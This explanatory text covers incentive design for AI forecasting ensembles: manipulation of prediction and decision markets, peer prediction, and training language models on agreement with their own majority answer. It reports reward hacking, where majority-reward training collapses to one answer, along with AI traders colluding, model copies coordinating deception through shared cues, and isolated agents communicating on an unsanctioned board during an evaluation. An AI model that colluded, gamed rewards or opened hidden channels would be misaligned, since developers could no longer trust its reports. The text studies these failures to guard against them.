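A member may also care about what happens because of the forecast. *Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a health agency that buys flu vaccine according to a market's forecast. A vaccine maker that trades in the market has a reason to push the forecast up. The paper analyzes two traders who each trade once, the first of whom also receives an outside payment that rises with the final price.

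Suppose both traders have evidence that is right 80% of the time, the price starts at 0.5, and the first trader's outside payment is 3b times the final price. If the first trader's evidence points to no, its honest report is 0.2. Reporting 0.8 instead costs it 0.83b in the market. But if the second trader believes the report, the expected final price rises from 0.2 to 0.64, which adds 1.32b to the first trader's expected outside payment. The second trader therefore can't trust a report of 0.8.

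A report of 0.9 is credible, however, because a trader whose evidence points to "no" would lose 1.36b by making it, more than the lie could earn. A trader whose evidence points to "yes" loses only 0.04b by reporting 0.9 instead of 0.8. In one equilibrium, it accepts this loss, the second trader infers its evidence, and the final price reflects what both know. The researchers compare this to a model of the job market in which able workers take costly courses to distinguish themselves from others. In other equilibria, the first trader reports the same number whatever its evidence, and information is lost.

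The solution works only if the second trader knows about the stake. A trader without a stake would honestly report 0.8, and a trader with a hidden stake could profit by copying that report. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that if the stake is uncertain and large enough, no equilibrium reveals all the information.

Zhou and colleagues' agents had a stake of this kind because they benefited from being selected. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier designed compensation that cancels an expert's stake in a decision when that stake is known. A developer who trains the members can avoid some outside stakes by choosing what to reward, but has less control over a model from a company that sells one of the products under discussion.

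Some members can change the outcome they are forecasting, as when a coding agent forecasts whether its own project will finish on time. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyzes two people who can trade on a result that their votes help determine. If the second is likely enough to trade, the first sets a price that lets them cooperate and split the profit, so the price no longer reflects the outcome the first would otherwise expect. In one example with a quadratic score, a 5% chance that the second will trade is enough.

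### Forecasts that decide what happens

A developer may ask the members how likely each of several actions is to succeed and then take the most promising one. The rejected actions never produce an outcome, so nobody can score the forecasts about them. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a forecaster can therefore gain more from some actions being chosen than from others.

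Suppose the market gives action A an 80% chance of success and action B a 30% chance. A member agrees about A but believes B's chance is 70%. If it only raises B's forecast to 70%, the developer still chooses A, and the member earns nothing. If it also lowers A's forecast to 60%, the developer chooses B, the worse action. The member then expects to earn 0.339b from correcting B's forecast and loses nothing for its false forecast about A. Othman and Sandholm proved that when the decision maker always takes the action with the highest forecast, no scoring rule makes honesty strictly the best choice.

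The known fix is to choose the action at random, giving every action some chance of being chosen, and to divide each payment by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the developer takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The member's correction to B then has the same expected payment, 0.339b, whichever action has the higher forecast. Lowering A's forecast no longer helps the member, and it reduces their expected payment by 0.092b because A's forecast now affects the payment too. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), members don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that every action could be chosen.

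*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that random choice sometimes forces the decision maker to take an action that looks worse. In the example, the average chance of success falls from 80% to 79%. Taking B only 1% of the time would reduce this drop to 0.1 percentage points, but the member would then gain or lose 84.7b on B. Random choice may be acceptable for picking which version of a program to test first, but hardly for choosing a patient's treatment.

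### Does pushing the price work?

Some people trade to move a price rather than to make money. Before the 1999 Berlin state elections, a party emailed its members urging them to buy its contracts, and the price moved temporarily. In a 2004 review, Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that such attempts had little visible effect except during a short transition.

Hanson and Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make a market more accurate. Suppose the correct probability is 0.7 and a manipulator pushes the forecast down to 0.5. Under the logarithmic rule, the manipulator expects to lose 0.082b, and the next member that knows the correct probability expects to earn the same amount by moving the forecast back. Traders who expect manipulation have more reason to gather information.

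A laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter supports part of this argument. They paid half of the participants extra for higher prices, and everyone knew that such participants existed, but not who they were. The manipulators tried to raise prices, but the others accepted trades at lower prices, and accuracy didn't fall. At a racetrack, Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and canceled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

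Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, found much more lasting effects on Manifold, where users trade with play money that they could convert into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 markets to have their price pushed up by 5 percentage points, pushed down by 5 points or left alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets began at 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

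The next table shows how much of the gap disappeared in the first week.

| Markets | Share of the gap that disappeared |
|---|---|
| All | 25% |
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% |
| Top quarter by number of traders | 37% |
| Question not on Metaculus | 23% |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% |

The differences by number of traders and by presence on Metaculus narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance, but they fit the researchers' model. In the model, a push lasts partly because risk-averse traders bet too little to undo it and partly because traders treat the new price as evidence. If they adopt the price as their belief, the push never fades. Traders who have a second source of forecasts, such as Metaculus, have less need to rely on the price.

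The markets were small, averaging 27 traders at the time of the push, and no push cost more than about $2 at the donation rate. A follow-up used 110 markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars. The researchers moved each price by 4 points, which cost about $16 on average. The gap seemed to close faster than in the first experiment, but prices in the markets they had pushed up stayed higher on each of the six days they tracked. Among markets with recent trading, the two experiments gave similar results.

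These findings don't directly contradict Hanson and Oprea, who considered a manipulator that other traders know about. On Manifold, nobody had told traders to expect one, and they could easily have mistaken a 5-point move for new information. The experiment measured how long the pushes lasted but not how much they reduced accuracy. If a price would otherwise have equaled the correct probability, an error of d adds d² to its expected Brier score. The 60-day gap implies an error of about 2.8 points in each direction, which adds only 0.0008.

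That may matter little for an average forecast, but it could change a decision that depends on whether the forecast crosses a threshold. Rasooly and Rozzi also made only one trade per market, and they suspect that a determined manipulator could have a larger effect by trading repeatedly.

### Automated traders

Automated traders don't necessarily correct such errors. Bots that look for mispriced markets did a large share of the trading on Manifold, yet the effects of the pushes persisted. Language models may soon trade more widely, since the brokerage Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. But most evidence about how AI traders behave still comes from experiments and simulations. Galanis's test of different starting prices is weak evidence about manipulation, because a real manipulator could push again after the others respond.

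Evidence from live markets in 2026 mainly concerns insider trading. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) proposes a way to detect it, and its examples include six new Polymarket accounts that made about $1.2 million by betting on a strike on Iran hours before it happened. The paper also cites an estimate by Mitts and Ofir that suspiciously well-informed traders made about $143 million on the site over two years. Neither figure separates AI traders from human ones. Insider trading also differs from manipulation because it usually moves the price toward the truth.

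Collusion among AI traders is a more direct concern. In simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025), trading programs trained by reinforcement learning colluded, which made the market less competitive and efficient. So a developer who trains members through repeated trading can't assume they will keep competing just because the rules reward each one separately.

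## Can members collude or copy under peer prediction?

Peer prediction compares members' reports only with one another, so members that agree on something other than the truth may never lose any reward for it. Scores, markets and wagers eventually compare reports with the actual outcome, even when members coordinate them.

Every scheme that only compares reports has uninformative equilibria, because when the other members ignore their evidence, a member's own evidence can't help it match them. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) points out that early designs often reward these equilibria more than honesty. Honest members sometimes disagree because they see different evidence, and they can avoid this by all giving the same answer every time.

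Jurca and Faltings found a partial remedy for groups of four or more, which pays a member the most when it agrees with most, but not all, of the others. Multi-task designs such as Dasgupta and Ghosh's go further by paying only for agreement beyond chance, but they can't detect what the members are agreeing about.

### A shared cue

Suppose members are asked to check draft answers and report whether each is correct. Half of the drafts are long and half are short. Two members skip the checking and report "correct" for long drafts and "wrong" for short ones. If length is unrelated to correctness, their reports don't help identify correct drafts. But they judge length the same way on 95% of shared questions, and their answers to unrelated questions match 50% of the time, so each earns 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. Honest members who are each right 80% of the time earn 0.18, and would have to be right about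 97% of the time to earn 0.45.

Neither member gains by returning to honest reports while the other still reports on length. An honest report would match the other member's report half the time on both shared and unrelated questions, so it would earn zero.

More recent designs reward reporting the cue even more. With four questions, Kong's determinant score gives an expected 0.20 for reporting the cue and 0.03 for reporting honestly. A reward equal to mutual information gives 0.49 for the cue and 0.07 for honesty.

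Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof that no equilibrium earns members more than honesty assumes that a member can observe only its evidence about the answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, drop that assumption and prove that no scheme can then guarantee that honesty earns the most, unless the developer knows in advance how the evidence is distributed. If reporting one feature of a question earns at least as much as reporting another, there is some setting in which the first feature is irrelevant to the answer and the second is the evidence. The rewards are the same in that setting because they depend only on the reports. If studying the evidence also takes effort, every member can prefer to report the irrelevant feature even when both features earn the same reward.

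People need a way to settle on the same cue, but copies of one model can do so without exchanging messages, because they share their weights and tend to react to length, wording or layout in the same way. They could even apply an exact rule, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. They would then always agree, and on balanced questions each would earn 0.50, the highest possible reward.

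The copies don't have to plan this either, because training reinforces whatever answers happened to agree. Even honest copies benefit from making the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.7 for one model. If two copies with that correlation are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 90.4% of balanced yes-or-no questions. Each earns 0.40, more than twice the reward of equally accurate members with independent errors.

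### The candy experiment

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on how people respond to peer prediction. Players imagined visiting a house on Halloween that was equally likely to be one where 20% of the candies were M&M's or one where 70% were, with the rest being gummy bears. Each player privately received one candy, claimed to have one kind or the other, and was paid according to how the players' claims compared. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds without communicating, though they could see a summary of earlier claims. Another 411 people played alone for a flat fee.

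The researchers tried four versions of Jurca and Faltings's scheme. The table's "unanimous" column gives the payment when everyone always claims the same candy.

| Payment rule | All honest | Unanimous | Games that settled on uninformative claims | Players honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% on M&M's | About 15% |
| Three players, both candies pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Not given |
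| Four players, unanimity unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a 3–1 split, 11% on near-random claims | 20% |
| Four players, unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | 16% |
| Flat fee, playing alone | $0.90 | – | – | About 67% |

Under the first rule, two honest players disagree 37% of the time, and a mismatch pays only $0.10 or $0.30. Many players began honestly and then switched to claiming M&M's. When both candies paid the same, players chose gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and some said afterward that they had done so deliberately. The four-player rules stopped most groups from settling on unanimous claims, but no four-player game ended with everyone honest. At most about 5% of three-player games did.

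The players who received a flat fee were alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the difference between them and the other players may come partly from playing in a group. Honesty was also the easiest choice for them, because seeing the candy took no effort. A flat fee would give an ensemble member no reason to study a difficult question. The experiment did not test any multi-task designs, most of which came later.

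Other experiments with people have had mixed results. For instance, John and colleagues (2012) found that psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices under Prelec's Bayesian truth serum than in a control group.

### Spot checks

A developer who can obtain some correct answers can check a random share of the reports against them. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown ask whether to pay for the unchecked reports with peer prediction or with a flat fee. They prove that the flat fee requires no more checks than peer prediction and gives a stronger guarantee of honesty. The proof assumes conditions met by every peer prediction scheme they knew of that needs no prior knowledge of the evidence.

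In the earlier example, members can report the length of a draft. Assume that studying a draft takes effort equal to 0.03 of reward, and that the reward for a checked report is its agreement with the truth beyond chance. An honest member earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on a checked question, and a member that reports length earns zero. If p is the share of questions checked, the two schemes compare as follows.

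| Payment for unchecked reports | What honesty requires | Share of questions to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0.30p > 0.03 | More than 10% |
| Peer prediction, all members switch together | 0.30p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03 > 0.45(1 − p) | More than 53% |
| Peer prediction, one member switches alone | 0.30p − 0.03 > 0.45(1 − p) | More than 64% |

With the flat fee, a member does better by being honest whatever the others do. With peer prediction, the checks also have to outweigh the reward for reporting length. But peer prediction has the advantage that if the members are already honest, honesty remains an equilibrium without any checks, since each member earns 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15 and would earn nothing by switching to reporting only length.

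Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the earlier paper's subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". They object that the paper holds the reward for a checked report constant. Doubling that reward in the example would cut the checks needed under the flat fee from 10% to 5%. They also note that the theorem covers only schemes in which agreeing on low-effort reports pays more than honest reporting, even when effort is free.

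In one simulation, 50 workers labeled 500 items with four possible labels and were paid according to how their scores ranked. At a moderate level of effort, correlated agreement motivated workers almost as well as checking half of the items. Plain agreement motivated them better than checking 60% of the items. But the simulated workers reported whatever they saw, and those who made no effort guessed independently, with no shared cue. Plain agreement is also the easiest scheme for workers to exploit by all giving the same answer.

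Xu and colleagues concede that the critique may be very strong where there are signals that take little effort to obtain. They give the example of people who label language models' answers, who can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative more easily than whether it is true.

Other researchers have tried to make peer prediction resist such cues. In a design by de Alfaro and colleagues, the organizer arranges members in layers, checks only the top layer against trusted reports, and compares each lower layer with the one above. If the top layer is honest, the next layer gains nothing by reporting length, so it is honest too, and so on down the layers. Kong and Schoenebeck instead reward members who have studied a question for also predicting the superficial answers of those who haven't. This requires the better-informed members to know what the others see.

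### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers have rewarded a language model for agreeing with its own majority answer. The model answers each question many times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. The attempts act as an ensemble of identical members rewarded for agreement, with no correction for matches expected by chance.

The early gains can be large. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter math model this way, with 32 attempts per problem. The training roughly doubled the model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, its best result essentially matched the result of training on the correct answers.

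With the third training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is an uninformative equilibrium, since a model that always gives one answer always agrees with itself. A similar collapse occurred on one of the other sets after more than two passes through the data. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that only a math-specialized model stayed stable with this reward under long training.

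Subtracting agreement across unrelated questions would remove the reward for giving the same answer to every question, but members would still be rewarded for making the same mistake as each other if that mistake changed from question to question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the majority drives a model's most likely answer toward a probability of 1, whether or not it is right. Suppose 9 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, 4 are right and 3 give other wrong answers. Then 13 of the 16 rewards are incorrect, because the 9 are rewarded and the 4 are not.

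*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains that such training can work because each step adds up updates from many questions. The sum of 100 updates is 100 times as long as one update if they share a direction, but only about 10 times as long if their directions are unrelated. Correct labels push the model in a common direction, while unrelated mistakes mostly cancel. On the five models they measured, updates from majority votes and from correct answers pointed in the same direction on average, within the margin of error. In one model's first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still favored the correct answer on 82% of them.

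The mistakes cancel only if they are unrelated. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a rule based on response length destroyed it. So response length, the cue that defeats peer prediction, also defeats majority reward. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble with widespread misconceptions and with questions that a model sees repeatedly, which fits the collapse after several passes through the data. Even in their own runs, training on correct answers produced a more accurate majority on new problems than majority reward did.

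### Stopping early, rephrasing and splitting the model

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping before the collapse, using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that uses agreement across original and rephrased versions of a question. Voting accuracy stayed stable under this method but dropped sharply under ordinary majority reward. Rephrasing should weaken cues that depend on wording, but it would not remove a misconception.

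Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, train two sub-models on different halves of the questions and reward both according to their pooled answers. The reward relies less on the majority when the pool is less confident. After training, they merge the sub-models into one. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter math model on six sets of competition problems.

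| Training | Average accuracy | Problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Agreement with own majority | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| *Co-rewarding* | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two sub-models | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The sub-models did better than *Co-rewarding* on four of the six sets, tied on one and did worse on one. When Tan and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, removing the second sub-model did the most harm. But all three methods that don't use correct answers reduced the share of problems that the model could solve in eight attempts, so an aggregator has fewer right answers to choose from. The sub-models also start from the same weights, so they can make the same mistakes. When their pooled majority answer was wrong, the rewards used for training were still off by an average of 0.505 on a scale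 from 0 to 1.

### Members that are supposed to be isolated

Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover a single deceptive member, not a group. They also tested four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with one, two or three instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver earned less than the honest copies, but deceivers earned more when there were two or three. With an expert of only 0.36 billion parameters, a copy generally earned more if it alone switched to honesty, however many deceived, although comparing honest and deceptive copies directly gave mixed results when three deceived. The deceptive copies answered separately, so a common instruction was enough to coordinate them.

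A developer also can't assume that isolation will hold. The AI evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation. Even when isolation holds, it blocks only messages, so members can still coordinate through a shared cue.

Using different models makes a shared cue less likely, but it doesn't make errors independent. Begin and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.40 across four model families. At that correlation, members that are each right on 80% of balanced questions would earn 0.31 for honest reports, compared with 0.18 if their errors were independent. The developer would need correct answers to find out how much of that reward comes from shared mistakes. Even a few correct answers help detect members that rely on the crudest cues. On 20 checked questions, honest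 members would get about 16 right, while members that reported only the length of the draft would get about 10.
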